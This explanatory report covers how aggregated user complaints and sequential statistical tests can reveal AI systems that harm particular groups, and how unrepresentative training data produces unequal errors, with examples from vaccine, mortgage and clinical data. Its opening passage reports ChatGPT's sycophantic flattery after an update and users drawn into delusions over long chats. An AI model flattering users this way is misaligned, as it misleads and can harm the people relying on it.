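Dai and colleagues think that OpenAI acted so decisively partly because likes and reposts worked as a rough vote, showing that many kinds of users shared the complaint. Sycophancy was unusually well suited to this because it affected nearly everyone and anyone could produce a funny or alarming example in a minute. Some people wrote absurd requests to see what the model would praise. Their posts proved that the fault existed, but not how often it affected people using ChatGPT normally.

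Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Some cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. National magazines and newspapers covered them, but Dai and colleagues saw no comparably decisive response from OpenAI. They accept that the problem was harder to solve, since reverting to an earlier version was not an obvious fix. They also suspect that a company can more easily treat individual stories as exceptions. A screenshot that shows flattery in one exchange cannot show a change that took place over a month.

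A dropped phone call is an even worse subject for a post because it leaves nothing to show, it affects a small group, and most readers could not reproduce it.

### Who does not report

Many people never find out that a system has treated them worse than others. David Heinemeier Hansson, the programmer who started the Apple Card complaints, could see the difference in credit limits because he and his wife had both applied for the card. Someone who applied alone and got a low limit would have had nothing to compare it with. Testing the card also required a real application, which can affect a person's credit rating, whereas anyone on Twitter could test the cropping algorithm for free.

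Other people know that something is wrong but lack the time or the language to report it. Even with training and a purpose-built website, students using WeAudit took more than 12 minutes on average to file their first report. Li and colleagues mention that internet access and childcare also limit who can take part in an audit. A person who speaks little English may be the first to notice a bad translation but struggle to report it on an English form. Companies can't easily solve this by recruiting testers, because half of the people Deng and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers, and so missed communities where they knew nobody. Recruiting more people from the groups most likely to be harmed also burdens them, since they have to look at insulting material about themselves. Deng and colleagues tested WeAudit on students partly to avoid placing that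 burden on marginalized communities at an early stage.

Some people do not know that AI had any part in what happened to them. Li and colleagues cite systems that assess people for housing, predict risks to children or direct police patrols. The people these systems affect most are not their users, so they have no account, no report button and no way to test the system. They may see only a letter or a visit from an official.

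Complaints can give a distorted picture of harm when some groups report problems more often than others. Suppose an assistant fails 100 patients in each of two groups. If 20% of those patients complain in the first group and 5% in the second, the clinics receive 20 complaints from one group and five from the other, and could wrongly conclude that the problem is four times as large in the first. Dai and colleagues cite studies of existing reporting systems in which reporting rates often differed between groups. Statisticians can partly correct for these differences.

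The clinics could also make it easier to complain. They could tell callers at the start that they are speaking to an AI system, which some laws require, and text them after every dropped call with a one-tap way to report a problem or ask for a receptionist. But they should not rely on the assistant to take complaints by phone, because it would hang up on the same callers.

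## How can many complaints reveal harm to one group?

A single complaint cannot prove that the clinics' assistant is biased, but a few hundred might. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. If 2% of the clinics' callers stammer but 6% of the people reporting dropped calls do, the ratio of the two shares is 3. Counting each group's complaints would not work, because a large group usually sends more than a small one however the assistant treats it.

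Their method flags a group when there is evidence that its long-run share of reports, q, is more than β times its share of the people exposed to the system, p, where β is a chosen factor. With β = 2, the clinics need evidence that people who stammer send more than 4% of reports in the long run. Six of the first 100 reports would not be enough, because if the long-run share were exactly 4%, chance alone would produce six or more about one time in five.

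The groups can overlap, so the clinics could test for harm to women, people over 75, and women over 75 at the same time. Groups can also be defined by something other than demographics. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and the clinics could compare phone lines or software versions. This might show that a timer on one line caused the problem.

### Why checking after every report causes false alarms

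An ordinary significance test assumes that someone fixes the number of reports in advance and checks the result once. The clinics would rather check after every report so that they can stop a harm early, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With a standard 5% test, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and someone who keeps checking forever will eventually get one. A sequential test sets a stricter threshold, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, α, however often anyone checks.

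Testing many groups creates a similar problem. If 29 independent tests each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 95%. Dai, Gradu and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of groups. Keeping the overall risk at 10% means limiting each of the 29 tests to about 0.34%. The correction works even when groups overlap, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances.

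### The counting test

The simpler of their two tests counts the reports from each group. After t reports, it flags a group if the group's count reaches

tβp + C√(2.07 · t · ln(k(2 + log₂t)²/α))

where k is the number of groups. The first term is the count to expect if the group's share were exactly βp. The second is an allowance for luck, which covers both the repeated looks and the number of groups. It grows more slowly than t, so a real excess will eventually exceed it.

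Suppose the clinics test ten groups with α = 0.1 and β = 2. After 100 reports, the first term for people who stammer is 4. With C = ½, the allowance is about 21.5, so the test flags them only if they sent at least 26 of the 100 reports, or 13 times their share of callers. The threshold is this high because C = ½ allows for as much random variation as a coin toss, but the count for a small group varies much less. Using C = √(βp(1 − βp)) lowers the threshold to 13 reports. However, the limit on false alarms is then only approximate, and a chance cluster in the first few reports could trigger a false alarm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore required at least 25 reports in one of their trials and 50 in the other.

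With C = ½, the number of reports needed grows roughly with 1/(q − βp)², so halving q − βp quadruples the number needed. If two groups have the same ratio, the test will usually flag the larger one first. It may therefore be slow to detect harm to people who stammer, who may be a small share of callers however badly the assistant treats them.

### The betting test

The other test imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above βp. Before each report arrives, the gambler chooses a stake, λ, between 0 and 1. The money then changes as follows:

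new money = old money × (1 + λ(x − βp))

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. For people who stammer, βp is 0.04. At the full stake, a report from the group therefore multiplies the money by 1.96, and any other report multiplies it by 0.96. The test flags the group when the money reaches k/α, which is $100 for k = 10 groups and α = 0.1.

If the group's true share is no higher than βp, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(q − βp), which is at most 1, so the gambler has no favorable bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is then at most 1 in 100. Across ten groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

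The stake starts at zero and adjusts after each report:

new λ = λ + 2.22z/(1 + sum of all z² so far)

z = (x − βp)/(1 + λ(x − βp))

The test replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Reports from the group push the stake up, other reports push it down, and the changes get smaller as evidence builds up. The gambler must choose the stake before seeing the next report, or the limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

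If people who stammer sent 10% of the reports, a gambler at full stakes would reach $100 after about 150 reports, and one who had to learn the right stake would need somewhat more. The counting test would need about 1,400 reports with C = ½ and about 200 with the smaller C. The betting test is usually the better choice because it is much faster than the strict counting test and limits false alarms just as firmly.

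### From a share of reports to a risk of harm

A flag shows that a group sends a disproportionate share of the reports. To conclude that the system harms the group more than average, the clinics must also assume something about who reports. Let ρ be the number of reports per harm in the whole population, and let ρ_G be the same ratio within the group. Both ratios count false reports. The group's relative risk, RR, is its rate of harm divided by the average rate.

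By Bayes' rule, q/p equals the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. Each reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the reports per harm, so

q/p = RR × (ρ_G/ρ)

If q/p is at least β, and ρ_G is at most b times ρ, then

RR ≥ β/b

If the test flags a group at β = 1.75, and no group sends more than b = 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, then the flagged group's true risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The clinics can choose β by multiplying the relative risk that would worry them by their estimate of b. They can also start with a low β and retest the same reports at higher values, and the limit on false alarms will still hold.

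The conclusion fails if the group over-reports by more than b. If its members send twice the average number of reports per harm, a ratio of 1.75 means their true risk is only 0.875 times the average. Differences this large can easily occur. In the earlier example, two groups each suffered 100 failures but sent 20 and 5 complaints. If the groups were equally large, the first group's ratio would be 1.6, even though both faced the same risk.

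Under-reporting hides harm. If the assistant drops calls from people who stammer five times as often as average, but they send only a fifth as many reports per dropped call, their ratio is exactly 1. More reports would not help, because they would give a more precise measure of how often the group complains, not how often its calls are dropped. The clinics should therefore never treat the absence of a flag as proof that the assistant is fair. They could estimate each group's reporting rate by checking a random sample of its calls and counting how many of the dropped callers complained.

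Dai, Gradu and colleagues also derive a bound on the absolute rate of harm. Let T be the reporting rate among people in the group whom the system harmed, and F the rate among the others, both as multiples of the population's average reporting rate. If h is the share of the group that the system harmed, then q/p = F + h(T − F), and so

h ≥ (β − F)/(T − F)

as long as T is larger than F. In their example, β is 1.5, F is 1 and T is 2, which means that the system harmed at least half the group. Real cases will rarely be so dramatic. When a harm is rare, its victims usually report far more than twice as often as the average person, and with T = 1,001 the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.05%.

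### Tests on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on two sets of past data, neither from a live reporting system for AI. One was the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. They wanted to know how soon the tests would have detected that myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, particularly affected young men after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and took each group's share of vaccinations from separate government data. The table gives the number of reports before each flag at β = 2 and the date in 2021 when the last of those reports arrived.

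| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, smaller C | 34 (February 22) | 256 (May 10) |
| Counting, C = ½ | 69 (March 28) | 530 (May 30) |
| Betting | 61 (March 23) | 241 (May 8) |

Even at β = 3, the betting test flagged the men after 80 reports. How many reports it took depended on their order. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

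The method might have saved time, since researchers confirmed the pattern in young men only in later studies. But Dai, Gradu and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis, which someone in 2021 would first have had to notice in doctors' early case reports. Setting β = 2 also assumed that no group files false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. Under that assumption, a flag proves only that some of the men really developed myocarditis after vaccination. Showing that the vaccine caused it requires a comparison with unvaccinated men.

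The other data set covered about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders in 2019. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio (their debt payments compared with their income). Journalists at The Markup had already found racial disparities in these data. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them with three assumptions about which rejected applicants would complain. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Each cell shows the average number of reports before the first flag, followed by the flagged group's true relative risk.

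| Who complains | β | Counting, smaller C | Counting, C = ½ | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.2 | 85; 1.62 | 2,002; 1.67 | 638; 1.70 |
| Everyone the lenders rejected | 1.2 | 69; 1.59 | 1,546; 1.60 | 519; 1.65 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 1.2 | 60; 1.50 | 1,065; 1.53 | 403; 1.65 |
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.6 | 886; 1.68 | 11,755; 1.73 | 4,157; 1.82 |
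| Everyone the lenders rejected | 1.6 | 586; 1.69 | 7,410; 1.72 | 2,714; 1.75 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 1.6 | 271; 1.05 | 4,668; 1.72 | 1,688; 1.71 |

The betting test needed about a third as many reports as the strict counting test, and the groups it flagged had equal or higher risks in nearly every case. The faster counting test was less reliable. When applicants with poor finances sent most of the complaints, at β = 1.6 it flagged groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal. The bound gave no protection in that simulation because one group sent 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm. Guaranteeing a relative risk of 1.2 would have required β = 1.2 × 2.7 = 3.24. The tests were already slow at β = 1.8, where the strict counting test flagged no group within 40,000 reports when mostly financially healthy applicants complained.

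The clinics can use the method to decide which group to investigate, but it is weak evidence of how much worse that group is treated. Lenders also consider more than one ratio, so even an accurate flag would not prove that a refusal lacked a good reason.

### Who should collect the reports and act on them

In their 2026 paper, Dai, Raji and colleagues call for "aggregated individual reporting", in which people affected by one system report their experiences, an organization analyzes the reports together over time, and certain results lead to action. News-based incident databases do not qualify, because they cover many systems and mostly record separate events. The researchers knew of no such reporting in mainstream use for AI.

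The organization in charge could be the developer, the deployer or a third party.

| Who runs it | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full records of the system and its updates | Change the system or restore an earlier version | May ignore or hide the findings |
| Deployer, such as a hospital | How its own staff and patients use the system | Change its rules for use and press the developer for a repair | Sees only its own users |
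| Third party, such as a charity | Little beyond the reports | Use publicity or go to court | May run out of money |

Third parties have had some success. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation gave YouTube users a browser extension for reporting videos they regretted watching. The reports showed that YouTube's recommendations led to a disproportionate share of these videos and people who did not speak English had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, a project that gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped drivers organize and contributed to legislation, but UberCheats, a similar browser extension, no longer exists.

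The information to collect depends on the harm. The statistical test requires only the reporter's group, but an engineer needs to know what happened. Some harms develop over weeks, so a form that covers a single answer would not suit someone worried about a relative's long conversations with a chatbot. The organization also has to decide who can report. If the clinics accepted reports only from people with a patient account, they would miss a report from a daughter who calls on her father's behalf.

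It should also decide in advance what result will lead to action. The clinics could promise that if the betting test flags any group at β = 1.5, they will run 400 comparison calls within a week and send that group's callers to a receptionist in the meantime. Without such a commitment, managers could keep asking for more data.

Public posts are easier to collect, but nobody knows how many people had the same experience and did not post. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracks discussions on Reddit. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues, it found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted this trend almost as it happened, but could not have worked out what share of users it involved.

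### Vaccine reports and financial complaints

What reports reveal depends heavily on what happens after people submit them. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, accepts reports of health problems after vaccination from patients, doctors, manufacturers and the public, whether or not they think the vaccine caused the problem. Staff then look for problems reported unusually often after a particular vaccine.

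In July 1999, the CDC published 15 VAERS reports of infants who had developed a bowel obstruction after receiving RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. It recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Later studies compared vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones and confirmed the risk, and the vaccine left the market. CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article by the physician Jake Scott, credits this success to those studies.

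VAERS doesn't record how many people received each vaccine. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) describes a study which found that reports of hepatitis after vaccination were more often serious when they concerned children. Without the number of doses, nobody could tell whether any vaccine raised the risk. Adults may also have reported more of their mild cases. Dai, Gradu and colleagues could run their test only because another agency database had the missing totals.

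The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also takes complaints from the public, but it sends each one to the company concerned, which has to respond. A customer may therefore get an answer that someone reporting to VAERS would not. Academics had found worrying trends in the CFPB's complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from such patterns. They blame the focus on resolving individual cases, since the data could be used for more than that.

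Outsiders now have less of that data. *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency said it would stop publishing people's descriptions of what had happened because it considered them one-sided. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* adds that the agency would also stop publishing charts of the data, and that consumer advocates expected patterns of misconduct to become harder to see. *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026) explains that the descriptions had contributed to several ProPublica investigations. Complaints are one-sided, as the CFPB says, but so are VAERS reports, and 15 of those were enough to justify an investigation.

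An AI developer could combine the two approaches by answering each person and also testing for patterns.

### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

A hospital study comes closer to a working system for AI. AI scribes listen to medical appointments and draft the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes comments that doctors at a large US hospital system sent through a scribe app. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors left written comments on only 467 appointments (0.93%), and 415 of the doctors never left one.

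The researchers used software to group similar comments, removed groups that had nothing to do with safety, and sorted the rest again. Of the safety comments, 18.5% described medication mistakes, such as wrong names or doses. Others described invented diagnoses or missing discussions of surgical risks. These reports helped the hospital see what could go wrong, but the researchers do not treat them as error rates.

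Doctors can correct a note without reporting the mistake, so the low number of comments is not reassuring. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Raj Ratwani of the hospital group MedStar Health says its evaluations of AI scribes found multiple errors in each appointment. Comments were far rarer, appearing on fewer than one appointment in 100, though the products and methods may differ.

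A few doctors also had a large influence on the results. One sent 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. Sleep medicine accounted for 17.2% of the safety comments, apparently because one specialist wrote so many. Dai, Huang and colleagues tried keeping at most ten comments per doctor, but the group of sleep medicine comments remained. A few prolific reporters would distort the statistical tests in the same way, since the tests treat reports as independent.

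The study did not test whether the scribe served some patients worse than others. Its safety filter removed a mostly positive group of comments, including some about transcription trouble when an interpreter was present. The hospital could compare the share of error reports that involve interpreters with the share of appointments that do. It would be better to check a random sample of notes from appointments with and without interpreters, because this wouldn't rely on doctors to report errors.

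### False and organized reports

A few false reports can make a fair assistant look biased against a small group. Suppose the assistant is fair and people who stammer send 2 of 100 reports, which is their expected share. If ten more people falsely claim to stammer and report dropped calls, the group's share rises to 12 of 110, or about 11%, and its ratio rises from 1 to about 5.5. False reports can also hide harm. If the group sends 6 of 100 genuine reports, its ratio is 3. Adding 400 false reports, 2% of them attributed to people who stammer, would reduce the ratio to 1.4.

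The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. It blamed abuse by credit repair companies and social media influencers and changed its complaint system, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). Organized complaints aren't necessarily false. A support group that helps its members report dropped calls may be revealing a problem that went unreported for years. But the clinics would have to recognize that the group's reporting rate had changed, or they could mistake the rise in complaints for a new fault.

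Paying for reports can have the same effect. In October 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced a plan that includes reimbursing doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). An objection in the CIDRAP article is that the payments would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not more people were hurt. The department proposed making the payments through the agency that runs Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65. If the payments covered only Medicare patients, older people's share of the reports would probably rise, and a test that assumed unchanged reporting rates could flag them by mistake.

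In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or vague reporting duties could fill an AI reporting system with poor-quality reports. They recommend requiring companies to report only narrowly defined, severe events at first, and leaving less serious harms to voluntary reports. This should keep the number of reports manageable, but detecting bias that consists of many small harms would then depend on volunteers, whose reporting rates are the hardest to estimate.

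The clinics have an advantage over a public database because their phone system records every call. They could match each complaint to a real call and count each caller once, which would stop people who had never called from distorting the results. A patient might still lie about stammering, but listening to a random sample of the reported calls would help detect this.

### The privacy cost

The test cannot find bias against a group that the database doesn't identify. Dai, Gradu and colleagues could not examine race in the vaccine reports because VAERS does not include it. But asking a patient about race or disability creates a sensitive record that could leak or be misused. Removing names may not hide who the patient is, because a combination of race, sex, age and clinic may fit only one person.

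The clinics could make the question optional, use broad age bands and delete the answers after the analysis. They should not detect stammering automatically from recordings, because that would mean making health judgments about every caller to protect a few. However, if half of the people who stammer leave the optional question blank, a true ratio of 3 will look like 1.5.

The clinics also need the group's share of all callers, which an anonymous survey could supply without adding anything to patients' records. But the tests treat this share as exact. If 20 of 1,000 callers in a random survey said they stammered, the true share could plausibly range from 1.3% to 3.1%. If people who stammer sent 6% of the reports, their ratio could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.6. If a survey of 1,200 callers also found that 2% stammered, the lowest plausible ratio would rise to just above 2.

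## How does unrepresentative training data cause unequal errors?

Suppose the clinics' assistant mishandles 2% of calls from fluent speakers and 20% of calls from people who stammer. If fluent speakers make 95% of the calls, the average error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

A developer who checks only the average error rate will think the assistant works well, even though it fails one group ten times as often as the other. Even halving the smaller group's errors would lower the average only to 2.4%.

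Training usually adjusts a model to make its average error on the training data as low as possible, so it tends to neglect groups with few examples, which have little influence on that average. Suppose a phone assistant has to learn how long to wait in silence before deciding that a caller has finished speaking, and it can learn only one waiting time for everybody.

| Waiting time | Errors, fluent callers | Errors, callers who stammer | Average if 5% of training calls involve stammering | Average if 50% do |
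|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 11% |
| Long | 3% | 5% | 3.1% | 4% |

When people who stammer make 5% of the training calls, the short wait has the lower average, so training selects it, though the developer may never have thought about stammering. Training selects the long wait once the share of calls from people who stammer exceeds 6.25%.

A more flexible model could learn to wait longer only when it detects signs of stammering. Reducing one group's errors would then no longer mean increasing the other's, but the model would need enough examples to learn those signs. With recordings of only three people who stammer, it might learn those three people's habits and still interrupt everyone else who stammers.

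### When the mix makes no difference

A shortage of examples from one group does little harm if the same rule works for everyone. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then fine-tuned it on 11 different mixes of data. Half the digits were red and half were green. Changing the share of red digits from 0% to 100% hardly affected accuracy on either color, because a digit's color has nothing to do with whether it is odd. But when the researchers reduced the share of digits under five, accuracy on those digits fell sharply, because learning that 7 is odd does not help a model classify 3.

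Results on real data were equally mixed. Leaving older patients out of a chest X-ray model's fine-tuning data did not worsen its performance on them. A skin-lesion model, however, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none of them. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on the group reliably predicted whether more data from that group would help.

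Alloula and colleagues found a better predictor inside the model. Before making its final decision, a model converts each input into a list of numbers. If two groups' lists look alike whenever the correct answer is the same, a decision rule learned from one group should work for the other. The researchers measure the difference with the total variation distance, ε, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If fine-tuning changes only the final decision step, then

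change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.02 and the same overall accuracy, changing the mix can move either group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. With ε = 0.5, the formula sets no limit, so a large ε shows only that a large change is possible. Estimates of ε also tend to be too high for small groups.

In two large X-ray models, balancing the data by camera view or imaging procedure raised average accuracy across groups by two or three points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect. Alloula and colleagues warn that companies could misuse such findings to avoid collecting data from marginalized groups. Their categories were also coarse, and comparing white patients with all others could hide a problem in one ethnic group. Stammering probably resembles the digits more than the colors, because it changes the pauses the assistant relies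 on.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Developers often call their data representative without explaining what they mean. The word has at least three meanings, and a dataset can fit one but not the others. The table assumes that people who stammer make 5% of real calls.

| Meaning | A training set of 10,000 calls that qualifies | Why it may still be inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the population | 500 calls from people who stammer | 500 may be too few to learn from |
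| Enough examples of every group, or coverage | 3,000 calls from people who stammer | Studio recordings may not sound like phone calls |
| Same conditions as in use | Calls over ordinary phone lines with normal background noise | Hardly any of the callers may stammer |

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses "representative" to mean that data matches the proportions of a population, and points out that nobody can demonstrate this match if the population's makeup is unknown. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) contrasts matching proportions with coverage, and recommends that people who publish data always state the target population, the purpose and the sampling method.

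Even then, a reader has to check what the data represent. According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), "representative" sometimes describes a subset of an existing dataset and implies nothing about the outside world. For example, a random tenth of a collection of studio recordings represents that collection well but is a poor sample of the clinics' phone calls.

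### What more data from one group buys

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the amount of training data:

error for group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The constants σ² and p describe how much the group's own data matter and how quickly their benefit fades, while τ² and q do the same for the total. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If one rule fits everybody, σ is zero and only the total number of examples matters.

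Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. In one of them, a model classifies pictures by whether the subject moves by air or by land, and the two groups are animals and vehicles. For animals, σ was 1.9, p was 0.47, δ was 0.0011 and τ was practically zero. These values give the following errors.

| Animal pictures in the training data | Predicted error on animals |
|---|---|
| 500 | 19.6% |
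| 1,000 | 14.2% |
| 2,000 | 10.2% |
| 4,000 | 7.4% |
| 8,000 | 5.4% |

Each doubling of the number of pictures reduces the error by a little over a quarter, so the first 500 extra pictures improve accuracy by more than five points, while the last 4,000 improve it by two. Extra vehicle pictures barely improve accuracy on animals.

A model that predicted the star ratings of book reviews behaved very differently. Suppose it is trained on 20,000 reviews, 2,500 of which are of history books. By the fitted formula, doubling the number of history reviews while keeping the total at 20,000 would reduce the average error on history books by less than 0.001 stars, whereas adding 20,000 reviews of other books would reduce it by about 0.04 stars.

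These figures are rough. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking their fitted values literally, because quite different values can fit the same data. Alloula and colleagues found similar curves so unstable that they fitted straight lines instead.

One might expect a training set with the same proportions as the population to give the lowest average error, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* recommends it for that purpose. Rolf and colleagues show that a different mix can do better. If γ_g is the group's share of the population and p is the same for every group, the best share of the training data for group g is

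(γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all groups

An invented case has 10,000 training examples, a small group that makes up 5% of the population, p = 0.5, and σ² = 4 for both groups, with the other terms set to zero.

| Examples from small group / large group | Error, small group | Error, large group | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 9,500 | 17.9% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
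| 1,230 / 8,770 | 11.4% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

Average error is lowest when the small group makes up about 12% of the data, more than twice its share of the population. This removes over a third of the small group's errors and raises the large group's error by only 0.2 points. An equal split closes the gap completely but makes the large group's results noticeably worse, so the developer has to decide how much of the large group's accuracy to give up for equality. In the experiments by Rolf and colleagues, average error on the pictures rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% of the training data. In a set of skin images, it rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%.

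### Which gaps more data can close

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

- Statistical bias is the error a model makes because it is too simple, or otherwise the wrong type, to fit the group's pattern. This is a technical term and does not by itself imply unfair treatment.
- Variance is the error that comes from having learned from one particular sample. A different sample would have produced different mistakes.
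- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information available.

The gap between groups A and B is then

|(noise_A − noise_B) + (statistical bias_A − statistical bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

More examples reduce variance, but reducing statistical bias requires a more suitable model, and reducing noise requires better information about each case. The assistant with a single waiting time has a statistical bias problem, because it would still choose the short wait after training on a million more calls in the same proportions.

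Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal error rates for both unless it gets new information or makes worse predictions than it could. Developers can estimate variance by retraining on different samples and seeing how much the predictions change. Noise and statistical bias are harder to measure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that this is because both depend on a comparison with the best possible model, which is usually unavailable.

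Chen and colleagues tested how well extra data reduced unequal errors in three cases. One model used 32,561 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The researchers estimated that about 4 percentage points of the gap would remain even with unlimited data. They also estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap in a model that predicted book ratings.

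The third case shows that a group's small share of the data does not always lead to higher error. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from doctors' and nurses' notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 70.8%.

### Other causes that look similar

Wrong labels can produce bias no matter how many people the training data include. A label is the answer a model learns to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its label was the cost of their care. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how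 sick Black patients were.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score that automatically qualified people for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. More records from Black patients would only have made the algorithm's predictions of their lower costs more precise.

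An ordinary accuracy check could have missed this because, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* therefore includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs.

The checklist also describes a stroke model that relied on records of sinusitis, accidental injuries and colon cancer screening. These have little to do with strokes, but they show that a patient often uses health care. The model may therefore work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

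Missing information can have a similar effect. In the census data, the income model missed 41.2% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs but 15.7% of the men. In other jobs the rates were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded information may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, recording jobs in more detail could help more than adding people to the data.

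Poor recordings or images also lose information. If a clinic that treats many people who stammer has a bad phone line, the assistant may make more mistakes with them because of the line. Collecting thousands more recordings over that line would not restore the missing sound.

Finally, the cutoff that turns a score into a decision can cause a gap. The income model classed people as high earners if their predicted chance of being one was at least 50%.

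| Type of error | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High earners whom the model missed | 44.8% | 38.8% |
| Lower earners whom it classed as high earners | 3.3% | 11.1% |

Fewer women than men in the data earned over $50,000, so the model generally gave women a lower probability of earning that much. As a result, it missed high earners more often among women and wrongly labeled people as high earners more often among men. A lower cutoff for women would identify more of the women who are high earners but also misclassify more of those who are not. Even with more training data, an imperfect model cannot equalize both error rates across groups and also give accurate probabilities within each group when the outcome is more common in one of them.

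### How to find the cause

A developer can test these explanations in roughly the following order, starting with the cheapest.

1. Collect test cases from each group under the conditions in which people use the system, and keep them out of the training data.
2. Measure each group's errors separately, with an interval for each rate. Count different kinds of error separately, since a cutoff may raise one kind and lower another.
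3. Check the labels and inputs. People who know the group should review a sample of the supposedly correct answers. If human listeners cannot understand a recording either, the line or microphone is probably at fault.
4. Change settings that require no training. If callers who stammer stop losing their calls once the clinics lengthen the timer, the timer was the cause.
5. Draw a learning curve for each group by training on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data, several times each with different random samples.
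6. Change the group's share of the training data while keeping the total the same, and test every version on the same cases.

If the error rate for people who stammer falls from 30% to 24%, 19% and then 15% as the developer adds training data, more data would probably help. If it falls only from 21% to 20.5%, 20.2% and 20.1%, more data of the same kind would achieve very little, and the developer should look for a missing input or an unsuitable model.

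The most direct way to test whether a group's share of the training data caused the unequal errors is to change that share. Alloula and colleagues changed it in steps of ten percentage points and repeated their main experiments nine times. The added examples should otherwise resemble the existing ones. If all the new recordings of stammering come from a quiet studio, the developer cannot tell whether the speakers or the studio changed the results.

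Both kinds of experiment become unreliable when developers extrapolate too far. Rolf and colleagues took ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to estimate the mix of genres that would minimize the worse-off group's error. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 4% for a new training set of 5,000 reviews, but from almost zero to 82% for a set of 40,000.

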